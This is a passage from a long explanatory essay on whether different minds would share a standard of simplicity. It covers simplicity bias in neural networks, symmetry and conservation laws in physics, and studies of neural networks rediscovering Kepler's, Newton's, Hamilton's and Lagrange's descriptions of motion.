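We can ask the same question about neural networks, the programs behind most current AI. A network's behaviour depends on many adjustable values called weights, which are random before training. Random weights play the same role as random programs in Solomonoff's prior, and researchers can measure which functions these weights produce most often.

A single artificial neuron is small enough to check by hand. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight of +1 or −1, adds a constant of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. There are 16 possible settings and 16 possible rules for turning two bits into one. If the settings were spread evenly over the rules, each rule would appear once, but half of the settings produce a constant output, four always 0 and four always 1. Another eight rules appear once each,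 and six never appear.

The constant rules are simple, so random settings favour at least some simple rules. But "copy the first input", which most people would also call simple, is one of the six missing rules, because neither weight can be zero. Another design would favour a different set of rules.

Larger networks have a similar preference. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that take seven binary digits as input. Such a network has 128 possible inputs and can represent about 3 × 10³⁸ different functions, most of them patternless. With random weights, the networks produced easily compressed functions far more often than patternless ones, enough to offset the much greater number of complicated functions. When Mingard and colleagues drew the weights from a wider range, small differences between inputs grew from layer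 to layer, and the preference for simple functions weakened.

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that a neural network's preference for simplicity comes from particular components and is not built into networks in general. One such component is the widely used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With other components, they could build networks that favoured functions of almost any level of complexity.

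In a later study, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney and colleagues used a search procedure to design the component for each task. For image recognition, the result was very close to the ReLU. For some other tasks, including predictions from tables of data, components that favoured more complicated functions did better.

Goldblum and colleagues found that even a language model with random weights tends to produce sequences of low complexity. Researchers in all of these studies have to choose a measure of complexity, usually a compression program or a count of rapid oscillations. These measures also depend on a choice of language, so the studies show that networks often tend toward what is simple by a particular human measure. Engineers also kept the ReLU because it worked well on the tasks they cared about. If today's networks share some of our bias toward simple functions,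 one reason may be that people discarded the designs that didn't.

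## Symmetry in relativity: laws that are the same for every observer

Every language and computer considered so far was somebody's choice, so none gave a neutral measure of simplicity. Relativity offers another way to look for a standard that doesn't depend on the mind using it. Physicists compare what observers record from many points of view and keep what the records have in common. A change of viewpoint that leaves the laws unchanged is a symmetry, and whatever stays the same under it is invariant. Brading and Castellani's *Symmetries and Invariances in Classical Physics* applies the same idea to shapes, such as a snowflake that looks the same after a 60-degree turn.

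### The interval

Suppose we measure time in years and distance in light-years, so that the speed of light, c, is 1. A spacecraft passes the Earth at 0.6 of the speed of light, and both set their clocks to zero. Later a lamp flashes on board. Observers on Earth calculate that it flashed at time t = 5 and distance x = 3. To find out what the crew measured, we use the Lorentz transformation, which converts the measurements of one steadily moving observer into those of another:

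t′ = (t − vx)/√(1 − v²)

x′ = (x − vt)/√(1 − v²)

With v = 0.6, the square root is 0.8. The crew's time is therefore (5 − 1.8)/0.8 = 4, and their distance is (3 − 3)/0.8 = 0, as expected for a lamp beside them. The crew of a second spacecraft that left the Earth at the same speed in the opposite direction would get yet another time and distance.

| Observer | t | x | t² − x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 5 | 3 | 25 − 9 = 16 |
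| Spacecraft with the lamp | 4 | 0 | 16 − 0 = 16 |
| Second spacecraft | 8.5 | 7.5 | 72.25 − 56.25 = 16 |

The observers disagree about the time and the distance, but none of them is wrong. They all agree on t² − x². Its square root, the interval, is 4, the number of years that passed on the crew's clock between the two events. Most other combinations of t and x differ between observers. For example, t² + x² is 34 for the Earth and 16 for the crew.

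### From symmetry to conservation

In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that each continuous symmetry of a theory comes with a conserved quantity, whose total never changes. A symmetry is continuous if we can apply it by any amount, as we can with a shift in position. Two particles on a line show how the theorem works.

Suppose the force between two particles depends only on their separation, so their potential energy is V(x₁ − x₂). If we shift both particles by the same small distance ε, their separation stays the same, and so does V. The force on a particle is the rate at which potential energy falls as it moves, so the shift changes V by −(F₁ + F₂)ε. Since V stays the same, the two forces must add up to zero. Force is also the rate at which momentum changes, so the total momentum p₁ + p₂ is constant. If one particle feels a force of 6 newtons for half a second, it gains 3 units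 of momentum and the other loses 3.

If a spring tied one of the particles to a post, shifting the pair would stretch the spring and change the energy, and the pair's momentum would not be constant. The symmetry returns if we also shift the post and the planet under it. In the same way, energy is conserved if the laws don't change with time, and angular momentum is conserved if they don't depend on direction.

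The theorem applies only to laws that come from an action, a quantity calculated for a system's whole history that barely changes when the actual history is altered slightly. For example, a weight bouncing on a spring in oil loses energy even though the law it obeys doesn't change over time. *On the action principle as a guide to substantive general covariance* (Struyve, 2025) describes an old trick for supplying an action by adding a variable that behaves like the same weight with time reversed, so that the total energy is constant. The physicists Morse and Feshbach admitted that this sacrifices "a certain amount of 'reality'".

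Human physicists used symmetrical laws for more than two centuries before they treated symmetry as a virtue. Wigner (1964), in *Symmetry and conservation laws*, notes that Newton's equations are the same in all places and directions, but that early physicists rarely mentioned this. Most mechanics textbooks from around 1900 did not state the general law of conservation of angular momentum.

### Weyl, Wigner and Nozick on objectivity

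According to *Weyl's search for a difference between 'physical' and 'mathematical' automorphisms* (2015), the mathematician Hermann Weyl equated objectivity in mathematics with invariance under a structure's automorphisms, the rearrangements that preserve all its basic relations. In Euclid's geometry, doubling every figure is an automorphism because it preserves all angles and proportions. Angles are therefore objective in that geometry, but absolute size is not.

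Weyl warned against applying this definition directly to nature, because in real space "neither the axioms nor the basic relations are given". We have to discover which rearrangements make no difference. Doubling an object's dimensions turns out to make a difference, because atoms have a definite size, so a house twice as long, wide and tall needs eight times as many of them.

The physicist Eugene Wigner thought invariance made physics possible. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960) gives the example of two heavy rocks that fall from the same height and land together. This was true in Pisa in Galileo's time and is true everywhere on Earth today. If the result had depended on the place and the date, nobody could have learned a law by repeating the experiment. The result also doesn't depend on whether it is raining or who drops the rocks. Wigner thought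 this second kind of invariance was just as necessary, but that no general principle covered it, so experimenters had to find out case by case what they could ignore.

In *Invariances* (2001), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that an objective fact is one that is invariant under various transformations, and that this explains why people can reach it from different angles and agree about it. He also thought objectivity came in degrees. He wrote that physicists treat the spacetime interval as more objective than distance or time alone, and that laws also count as more objective when they are invariant under various transformations.

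Colin McGinn, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, objected that distance depends on the observer's motion but not on anyone's mind. The distance of 3 light-years measured from Earth is a public fact that the crew can calculate for themselves. McGinn also noted that a bottle keeps its shape when someone moves it and keeps its position when someone paints it. By Nozick's test, either shape or position could be the more objective property, depending on which change we consider.

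McGinn is right about distance, but Nozick could still rank facts by how many changes of viewpoint leave them the same. The length of a rod stays the same when we turn the rod or carry it next door, but not for an observer who flies past at high speed. The spacetime interval between two events stays the same under all three changes. This ranking is useful, but it compares facts about the world as seen by observers in different states of motion, and none of the changes replaces one kind of mind with another.

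### Why any reasoner might find these symmetries

There is still a good argument that very different reasoners would discover the same symmetries. One such reasoner might run a thousand stations across the Galaxy, each of which has measured the force between two standard electric charges ten times. If it pools the data instead of treating each station separately, it has ten thousand measurements to average rather than ten, and the random error in the average falls by a factor of about 32. Pooling works only if the law is the same at every station. A reasoner that tries it will find that its predictions improve, whether or not it values elegance.

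The same reasoning leads to the Lorentz transformation. If some of the stations move at high speed relative to others, the reasoner can't combine their times and distances without converting them, and only a conversion rule equivalent to Lorentz's will make the records agree.

Symmetry can also show that a law is wrong before anyone tests it. Earman, in *Laws, Symmetry, and Symmetry Breaking; Invariance, Conservation Principles, and Objectivity*, gives the example of Descartes's rules for collisions. Under one rule, a heavy body that strikes a lighter one at rest pushes it along. Under another, a light body that strikes a heavier one at rest bounces back and leaves the heavy one where it was. But these are the same collision seen by different observers. Suppose a 2-kilogram ball moving at 3 metres per second hits a 1-kilogram ball at rest. Under the first rule, they move on together. To someone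 running alongside the heavy ball, however, the heavy ball is at rest and the light one comes in at 3 metres per second, so under the second rule they separate. Huygens and Leibniz were sure that the rules were wrong, although neither had done the experiments.

A reasoner can find these symmetries only if it first separates laws from circumstances. Earman writes that the symmetries are in the laws of the phenomena and "not in the phenomena themselves". On the Earth's surface, down is very different from sideways, and moving things come to rest unless something pushes them. Aristotle built both facts into his physics. A creature that never left the bottom of an ocean might do the same and predict its surroundings quite well. The argument is therefore strongest for reasoners with varied data, which a superintelligence would presumably have.

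It also supports only the symmetries that relate the stations to one another. Wigner did not conclude that every successful science must resemble ours. A Princeton student had asked him how we know that a theory built on the phenomena we ignore could not explain just as much while having little in common with ours. Wigner admitted that "we have no definite evidence" against such a theory. He compared physicists to a man with a bunch of keys who opens every door on the first or second try and begins to doubt that each door has only one key.

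### Kretschmann's objection

The pooling argument assumes that a symmetry carries information about the world. In 1917 the physicist Erich Kretschmann argued that general covariance does not. A theory is generally covariant if its equations keep the same form in all coordinate systems, including ones that bend or accelerate. Einstein had presented general relativity as the result of a search for this property, but Kretschmann objected that anyone with enough mathematical skill could rewrite any theory of space and time to have it. His objection closely resembles the trivialisation argument, with symmetry in place of brevity.

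Norton's *General covariance, gauge theories, and the Kretschmann objection* shows how to rewrite special relativity so that its equations hold in any coordinates. In the usual version, the squared interval is t² − x² − y² − z², with fixed coefficients of 1 and −1. The rewritten version replaces these coefficients with a table of numbers, g, that can vary from place to place, and adds an equation saying that spacetime has no curvature. This is like replacing the straight grid on a sheet of graph paper with wavy lines. The formula for distance becomes more complicated, but the paper is still flat. The new equations predict exactly what the old ones did.

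Norton also shows that we can write E = mc² in Newton's mechanics. A body's kinetic energy there is K = ½mv². If we define E as 2K and use the letter c for the body's speed, we get E = mc², but this is only Newton's formula in new notation and implies nothing about nuclear energy. For example, a 2-kilogram ball moving at 3 metres per second has a K of 9 joules and an E of 18 joules, which is 2 × 3².

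Norton accepts Kretschmann's objection as long as people are free to reformulate a theory however they like. Once they fix the equations and what the symbols stand for, every formal property has content. The formula in the doctored mechanics still gives kinetic energy as half the mass times the speed squared. In general relativity, general covariance means that spreading all the fields differently over the points of spacetime changes nothing physical, so the points have no independent identity. This was not obvious, and it now causes problems for physicists seeking a quantum theory of gravity.

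The physicist James Anderson proposed a way to separate the symmetries of the laws from this freedom of notation. He looked for absolute objects, the parts of a theory that are the same in every situation it allows, apart from changes of coordinates. In the rewritten special relativity, the flat geometry is one of these. The true symmetries are the changes that preserve it, which are shifts, rotations and changes in steady velocity, and all other changes of coordinates are only notation. In general relativity, matter alters the geometry, so Anderson thought there was no absolute object and every change of coordinates was a true symmetry.

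Struyve reports that this test seems to misclassify some theories, and that on one refinement of it, even general relativity has an absolute object. Others have proposed that a theory is covariant in the substantive sense only if its equations follow from a suitably symmetrical action. Struyve shows that this condition is too easy to satisfy. Let f be a quantity that is zero when spacetime is flat. We introduce a variable λ and use the sum of λf² over all of spacetime as the action. Varying λ gives f² = 0, so spacetime must be flat. Varying the geometry adds no further condition, because every term it produces contains a factor of f, which is zero. The variable λ can then take any value and affects nothing we can observe. As with Feynman's U = 0, the construction works because squaring a condition hides it without changing what it requires.

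Norton mentions that some people have tried to block such rewritings by requiring the new formulation to be simple. That doesn't help here, because if we need a standard of simplicity to tell real symmetries from those that are only a matter of notation, we can't use the real symmetries to justify the standard.

Experiments can often distinguish the two. Passengers in a smoothly moving train with the blinds down can't measure its speed by rolling balls on the floor. On a merry-go-round, the balls curve to one side. The rewritten form of special relativity has equations for both sets of passengers, but the balls on the merry-go-round still curve. Steady motion in a straight line is therefore a symmetry of the laws, and rotation at a constant rate is not. A reasoner that can move its laboratory can discover this without comparing the lengths of equations.

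### A symmetry that failed

Until 1957 most physicists assumed that the laws of nature were also the same in a mirror, a symmetry called parity. It holds for gravity and electromagnetism, and it seemed too basic to need testing. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang reviewed the published experiments and found that none had tested it for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay.

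Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues then did the test with cobalt-60, whose nuclei spin and give off electrons as they decay. They cooled the cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and used a magnetic field to line up the spins. If parity held, equal numbers of electrons would come out in both directions along the spin axis. Instead, more came out in one direction, and when Wu's team reversed the field, that direction reversed too.

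Cobalt nuclei that spin anticlockwise, as seen from above, send most of their electrons down. In a mirror on the wall, the nuclei spin clockwise, but the electrons still go down. Real cobalt nuclei that spin clockwise send most of their electrons up, so the mirror shows something that doesn't happen, which breaks the mirror symmetry.

Wolfgang Pauli, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, had said he would bet a large sum on a symmetrical result. Afterwards, many physicists hoped that the laws would at least stay the same if we reflected everything in a mirror and also swapped matter with antimatter. In 1964 an experiment on particles called kaons showed that this combined symmetry also fails, though only slightly.

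The pooling argument gives no reason to expect parity, because a reasoner can move its instruments, rotate them or set them in motion, but can't turn them into their mirror images. Physicists had extended parity from forces where it worked to the weak force, where nobody had tested it. Wu's result is also a problem for anyone who wants to derive a taste for symmetry from objectivity. Observers anywhere in the Galaxy could repeat the experiment and get the same result, so by Nozick's standard the asymmetry of the weak force is as objective as the spacetime interval.

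### From observers to minds

The fact that the same laws hold for observers in different places and states of motion doesn't imply that minds with different architectures would count the same laws as simple. A defender of a universal standard of simplicity must also assume that changing minds is like changing observers, with a rule that converts each mind's description into the other's and preserves what each finds simple. The Lorentz transformation converts descriptions between observers, but nobody has written down an equivalent rule for minds.

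According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Hermann Weyl*, Weyl compared objects to points on a plane, subjects to coordinate systems, and an object's appearance to the coordinates of a point. Two subjects then give a point different numbers but can always translate between them. The analogy works because all the subjects are coordinate systems of the same kind, so it covers a subject who is somewhere else but not one who doesn't use coordinates.

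Even when a translation exists, it may not preserve simplicity. Suppose a creature locates events by radar. To reach the lamp as it flashes, a signal from Earth would have to leave in year 2, and its echo would return in year 8. The creature might record the flash as (2, 8) where we would write t = 5, x = 3. The squared interval is then 2 × 8 = 16. The crew, next to the lamp, would record (4, 4), which also gives 16. In this notation a change of speed multiplies one number and divides the other by the same factor, here 2. The creature would find the same symmetry as Einstein, but might think our squares and minus sign were an awkward way to write it.

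The philosopher Thomas Nagel in effect asserts part of the missing premise. As McGinn describes his view, the facts of physics are objective because intelligent beings with different senses can grasp them, whereas only a being that has smelled a rose can know what the smell is like. This may well be true, but beings with different senses could understand a law without finding it simple. Nozick seems to have been more cautious. According to a description of his book on AbeBooks, a site for booksellers, truth is not socially relative among human beings, but "extraterrestrials are another matter".

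A better way to supply the premise is to show that symmetry shortens descriptions so much that the choice of language hardly matters. Suppose that two particles can each be at any of 100 places on a line, and that we list the force for every pair of places, using ten bits per entry. Without symmetry, the list has 10,000 entries and takes 100,000 bits. If the force depends only on the separation, which ranges from −99 to 99, the list has 199 entries and takes 1,990 bits. If neither list has any other pattern, the invariance theorem guarantees that the symmetric law will be simpler on both of two computers, as long as each can simulate the other with a program shorter than about 49,000 bits. Very different minds might meet that condition.

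But the guarantee fails when the asymmetry is easy to describe. For example, a few dozen bits are enough to specify that a force is 1 percent stronger to the left of a given point. Two minds could disagree about whether a law with that asymmetry is simpler than a symmetrical rival that needs a slightly longer formula. Most serious disputes in physics, including the one over parity, involve asymmetries that are easy to describe. The argument therefore gives different minds a common reason to prefer symmetrical laws to a patternless list, but not to prefer the most symmetrical of several short laws.

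Wigner's account of symmetry raises a further doubt. In a passage that Earman quotes, Wigner and two colleagues say that invariance principles make sense only if we divide our knowledge into laws and initial conditions, the facts about how things happened to start. In an extract in Brading and Castellani (2009), in *Classic texts*, Wigner calls this division an artifice. He says the world is too complicated for the human mind to understand completely, so people attribute the complications to accident and look for simple laws in what remains. In a quotation on the website Today in Science History, he goes further and says that someone who knew every event in the world would have no use for the laws of physics.

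No physical reasoner could know every event, so any such reasoner would need some way to separate laws from initial conditions. It might still separate them differently than we do. Kepler looked for a law that would fix the number of planets and the spacing of their orbits, but modern astronomers treat both as accidents of the solar system's history. A mind that could follow that history in detail might find general rules where we see initial conditions.

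### Symmetries found by machine learning

Computer programs can now search for symmetries in data, which gives us a limited way to test whether systems unlike ourselves find the same ones. *Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery* (Yang, Walters and colleagues, 2023) describes a program with two competing neural networks. The first generates transformations of the data, and the second is trained to distinguish the transformed data from the originals. If it can't, the transformation is probably a symmetry. On data about the particles that top quarks produce, the program recovered the Lorentz transformations, which leave the interval unchanged.

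This result is impressive because nobody told the program about relativity. But its designers described each particle by its energy and three components of momentum, and had the program look for linear transformations, which only multiply these numbers by constants and add the results. Lorentz transformations are linear in these quantities. Physicists chose to describe particles this way partly because of relativity, so the data format already reflected some of Einstein's work.

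In *Machine Learning Hidden Symmetries*, Liu and Tegmark (2022) used a neural network to search for coordinates that reveal a system's symmetries. They wrote down equations that a system satisfies if it has a given symmetry, and the network looked for coordinates in which the equations came closest to holding. They tested it on the formula for a non-rotating black hole that Karl Schwarzschild found in 1916. In his coordinates, space around the hole is curved. The program rediscovered the coordinates that Paul Painlevé and Allvar Gullstrand had found in the early 1920s, in which space at any one moment is flat and every place in it has the same geometry. Most curved spacetimes have no coordinates that do this, so the result reflects a fact about black holes and not just a convenient notation. However, people had decided which symmetries were worth looking for.

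Work on image recognition offers more direct evidence about architecture. A cat is still a cat if it moves a little to the left, and engineers designed convolutional networks, a common type, to treat shifted images alike. Transformers, the type behind most language models, don't have this symmetry built in to the same extent. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured how closely hundreds of trained networks followed it. Larger and more accurate networks tended to follow it more closely, whatever their type, and some transformers did so better than convolutional networks.

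That is roughly what the pooling argument predicts, since learners with different designs came to share a symmetry by becoming good at the same task. But people set the task. They labelled the photographs without regard to where in the frame the cat was, and engineers often shift and crop the images during training to encourage this symmetry.

It is less clear whether a learner with enough data needs a built-in symmetry. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict how rigid objects collide. Those with the symmetries of space built in learned from fewer examples. Ordinary transformers could catch up if they trained for long enough on rotated and shifted examples, but they did worse for any given amount of computing.

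To make the network simpler, the designers of AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version of the protein-structure program, left out the rotational symmetry that was built into part of the previous version. Instead, they trained the new network on molecules turned at random, so that it could learn from examples that a molecule's orientation doesn't matter.

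## Neural networks trained on orbits and oscillators

Liu and Tegmark's program searched for symmetries that people had chosen in advance. A more open test is to give a neural network only the positions of planets. If a network that had been taught no astronomy arrived at Newton's law of gravity, that would suggest that any good learner would find the law from the planets' motions. Researchers have recently tried this, and have run a similar experiment with springs and pendulums.

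### A transformer that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated solar systems. A transformer predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it, using a mechanism called attention to set how much each earlier item counts. The number of earlier items it can use is its context length. In this study, the items were coordinates rather than the pieces of text used in language models.

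The network had 109 million weights and was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, whose positions were listed at intervals of a week or six months. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

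Accuracy alone doesn't show that the network had learned Newton's law, since Kepler also predicted orbits well without knowing about gravity. Nobody can read a law directly from the network's 109 million weights, so Vafa and colleagues developed a test they call the inductive bias probe.

### The inductive bias probe

The probe gives a trained network many small new tasks, with a few examples of each, and examines its answers to cases the examples leave out.

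The simplest version uses a counter on a row of five squares. From square 1, the moves "right, right, left" and the single move "right" both take the counter to square 2. Vafa's team first trained networks to continue such sequences with legal moves. They then made a rule by assigning 0 or 1 to each square at random, and fine-tuned the networks on it, which means training them a little further on a few examples. A network that keeps track of the counter's square should give both sequences the same answer under any such rule. It should also give different answers, under some of the rules, to sequences that end on different squares.

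Every network made only legal moves, but they generalised differently. One score measures how consistently a network gives the same answer to sequences that end on the same square, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect). The transformer scored 0.48. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory after each move, scored 0.78. Both had learned the same game, so the difference came from their architecture.

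For planets, the equivalent of the square is the set of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine all later motion in Newton's mechanics. Vafa and colleagues created 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples of a simple function of these quantities, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each task. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

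This version of the probe is less neutral than the one with squares, where two sequences either end on the same square or don't, whatever notation a network uses. A function that is simple in terms of positions and velocities may be complicated in terms of the length and width of an ellipse. A network that represented orbits by their shape could therefore fail some of these tasks because they are simpler in Newton's variables than in its own.

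### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa's team also tested for Newton's law directly. They fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet, using 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on about 9,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, to express its predictions in terms of the two masses and the distance r. They repeated the search on five samples of predictions, which they call galaxies.

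| | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these makes physical sense. In the second formula, the force doesn't depend on distance, and its largest possible value is less than twice its smallest. The simulated planets ranged from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and Newton's force falls by a factor of 19,600 over that range.

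Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it lacks Newton's law. All five formulas describe the answers of one fine-tuned network, and the search could combine only additions, multiplications, sines, cosines, exponentials and inverses. If the answers had no clear pattern in terms of mass and distance, the search would probably return a different odd formula each time. When Vafa's team applied the search to a simple model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the search can find a pattern when there is one.

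Experiments with the board game Othello give a better idea of what such networks learn instead. Vafa's team trained networks on lists of moves and then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had kept the information their original task required and lost some of the rest.

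Predicting these orbits didn't require knowledge of forces. Vafa's team left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, and they calculated the positions with Kepler's equation. A human astronomer who had only these data, and had never seen a stone fall, would have had little reason to look beyond Kepler's laws.

### Which constraints lead to Newton

In their reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to three missing inductive biases, one of which is smoothness in space. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin with its own list of 768 numbers, which started out random. The lists for neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike at first than the lists for distant ones, and the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

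Vafa's published network learned this only partly. When Liu's team tried to recover positions from its codes, the best R² was 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without reliable distances, a network is unlikely to learn how gravity depends on distance. In smaller experiments with one-dimensional waves, a network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map when the number of bins doubled. Liu's team avoided the problem by using ordinary numbers as coordinates.

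Ordinary numbers also let small errors build up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into its star or flew away. The second bias, stability, corrects this. Liu's team added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the network learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong positions.

Even with both changes, the network didn't use forces. Liu's team then introduced the third bias, locality in time, by cutting the context length from 100 positions to two. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's present position and velocity determine where it goes next, and two recent positions are enough to estimate both.

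One step of an orbit shows why this should lead to forces. In the simulation's units, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 might move from (0.98, −0.20) to (1.00, 0). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.02, 0.20). Instead it reaches (0.98, 0.20), which is 0.04 closer to the star. That difference is the planet's acceleration, 1, multiplied by the square of the time step, 0.2². A network given only the last two positions must make this correction to predict accurately, so it has to calculate something equivalent to the force.

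Liu's team used linear probes to check what the networks had learned. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal values, fitted to match a chosen quantity as closely as possible, and R² measures how good the fit is.

| Quantity | R² with a context of 2 | R² with a context of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size, shape and direction of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

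The solution the network learned therefore depended on the length of the context. With 100 positions, it apparently fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With two, it calculated forces. The Kepler-like network was also more accurate over long predictions, because an error in one position has less effect on a curve fitted to many. Liu's team got Newton's solution by withholding earlier positions that would have improved the predictions.

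None of these constraints specifies gravity or an inverse square, but the third draws more on knowledge of Newton's physics than the others do. Liu's team chose a context of two because they knew that Newton's equations need only two recent positions. They also gave every star the same mass. A network with such a short context would have had trouble with Vafa's simulations, where the stars' masses varied, because two positions aren't enough to tell whether a star is light or heavy.

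As Vafa and colleagues point out, linear probes can show that a network contains some information without showing that the network uses it. Probes also detect only the quantities researchers look for. Liu's team looked for Kepler's and Newton's, so it could have missed any others the network used.

In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu, the reply's lead author, concludes that more than one model of the world can work. He notes that people can predict the path of a ball without knowing Newton's equations, and that humans in a parallel universe with the same laws might have developed a fundamentally different physics. But he also expects more varied tasks to favour Newton's laws, since continuing a curve fails when motion is chaotic. If so, a learner given enough different problems might find forces without anyone shortening its context, and the paper's claim that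 the law is "impossible to learn" without these biases would be too strong.

### Two ways to describe a spring

Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces are different theories, since the ellipses can't explain a falling stone. Physicists also have two formulations of mechanics that make the same predictions as each other. William Rowan Hamilton and Joseph-Louis Lagrange each found a way to derive a system's motion from a single quantity instead of a list of forces. In simple cases, the Hamiltonian is the kinetic energy plus the potential energy, and the Lagrangian is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. (Adding up the Lagrangian over a system's history gives its action.)

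Consider a weight of mass 1 on a spring of stiffness 1, in suitable units. If the spring's stretch is x and the weight's velocity is v, the kinetic energy is ½v² and the potential energy is ½x². As the weight bounces, it might pass through these states:

| Stretch x | Velocity v | Hamiltonian | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 12.5 | −12.5 |

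The Hamiltonian is the total energy, so it stays constant while the Lagrangian changes. Each has its own rule for calculating the motion. In Hamilton's, momentum changes at the rate −∂H/∂x, which is −x here. In Lagrange's, ∂L/∂v changes at the rate ∂L/∂x. Since ∂L/∂v is v and ∂L/∂x is −x, the acceleration is again −x. Both rules predict the same motion for this spring, so a preference for one formulation can't be based on those predictions.

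### A choice of 172 terms

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, built a network that could learn either description. For each physical system, one part of the network learns a quantity S that depends on position and velocity, and could turn out to be the Hamiltonian, the Lagrangian or something else. Another part, which all the systems share, calculates the acceleration as a weighted sum of terms. Each term is one of four basic quantities, either alone or multiplied by one or two of six factors. The four quantities are the position, the velocity and the two slopes of S (how fast it changes with each). The six factors are the second derivatives of S and their inverses. This gives 4 + (4 × 6) + (4 × 6 × 6) = 172 terms.

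The spring needs only one of these terms, the position x with a weight of −1. The trained network predicted the spring's motion well. The training procedure penalised unnecessary weights, but 42 terms still carried 99 percent of the total weight. This theory is much more complicated than ours by number of parameters.

Most of the 42 terms, however, duplicated one another. If S is x² + v² + xv, for example, its second derivatives are the constants 2, 2 and 1. One of the 172 terms is x multiplied by the first constant, or 2x, and another is x divided by the second, or x/2. The network can get −x from −½ times the first term, from −2 times the second, or from countless combinations of the two. In the language of Dubova and colleagues, the theory is complex by components but simple by constraints, because together these components can only produce a multiple of x.

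Fu and colleagues then added more systems one at a time: a pendulum, a body moving under gravity, a spring moving at close to the speed of light, and finally two invented systems. The number of significant terms fell as the list grew, because fewer combinations worked for every system. One network used 20 significant terms for the ordinary spring at first, but only 6 by the time it had also learned the next three systems.

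The order of the systems also mattered. Networks that started with the spring kept using terms in x for the later systems, while networks that started with harder ones relied more on the velocity and the slopes of S. We would expect something similar from McAllister's account of scientists' tastes, in which earlier successes shape what people value later.

Fu and colleagues compared S with kinetic and potential energy to find out which description matched the networks better. They counted S as a Hamiltonian if both energies contributed to it with the same sign, and as a Lagrangian if the signs were opposite. When networks learned only the spring or the pendulum, more than 90 percent found something like the Hamiltonian. As harder systems were added, the networks moved towards the Lagrangian. For a double pendulum, the Lagrangian matched the networks' calculations with an R² of 0.97, compared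 with 0.73 for the Hamiltonian. For the fast spring, the scores were almost the same, at 0.9999 and 0.9995.

The researchers' choice of coordinates had a large effect on the networks' preference for the Lagrangian, so the preference does not show that the Lagrangian is simply the better description. They gave the networks positions and velocities, whereas Hamilton's rule requires momentum. For an ordinary spring this makes no difference, because momentum is mass times velocity. But a particle of mass 1 at 0.6 of the speed of light has a momentum of 0.75, and a network that uses 0.6 as the momentum will get the motion wrong. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their coordinates prevented the Hamiltonian from fitting the harder systems, and that the shift toward the Lagrangian is therefore not very surprising. A summary on their institute's website leaves out this effect and says that the preference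 emerged "with nobody steering it toward either framework". If the networks had received momentum instead of velocity, the Hamiltonian might have done better.

People also designed the list of 172 terms, which includes the terms used in both human formulations. Fu and colleagues suggest that there is no third description of mechanics, but they searched only for descriptions that use terms from their list. They trained up to 1,000 networks at a time, and networks that learned the same system mostly agreed. But these networks differed only in their random starting weights, so their agreement is weak evidence about learners with different architectures. In early trials, networks with other designs were much less stable during training.

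### Other rediscoveries

Earlier programs found human laws more easily, usually because people had built more physics into them. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson reported that a program had found the laws of springs and pendulums from motion-tracking data without prior knowledge of physics. In 2012 Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer showed that the program's method of judging formulas already contained Hamilton's equations and Newton's second law. Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from thirty years of data on the real solar system, but Vafa and colleagues note that the network's design imposed Newton's laws of motion. The design therefore already assumed a force, and the network had to find how that force depends on mass and distance.

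A 2025 program called AI-Newton started without concepts of mass, energy or force and developed its own while working through 46 simulated experiments. It arrived at quantities that correspond to mass and energy, and at Newton's second law and his law of gravity. This is better evidence that the human law is a natural stopping point, because the program had to explain many kinds of motion at once. But its designers decided how it could combine quantities into concepts and rewarded concepts that led to simple, general laws, so a human preference for simplicity was built in from the start.

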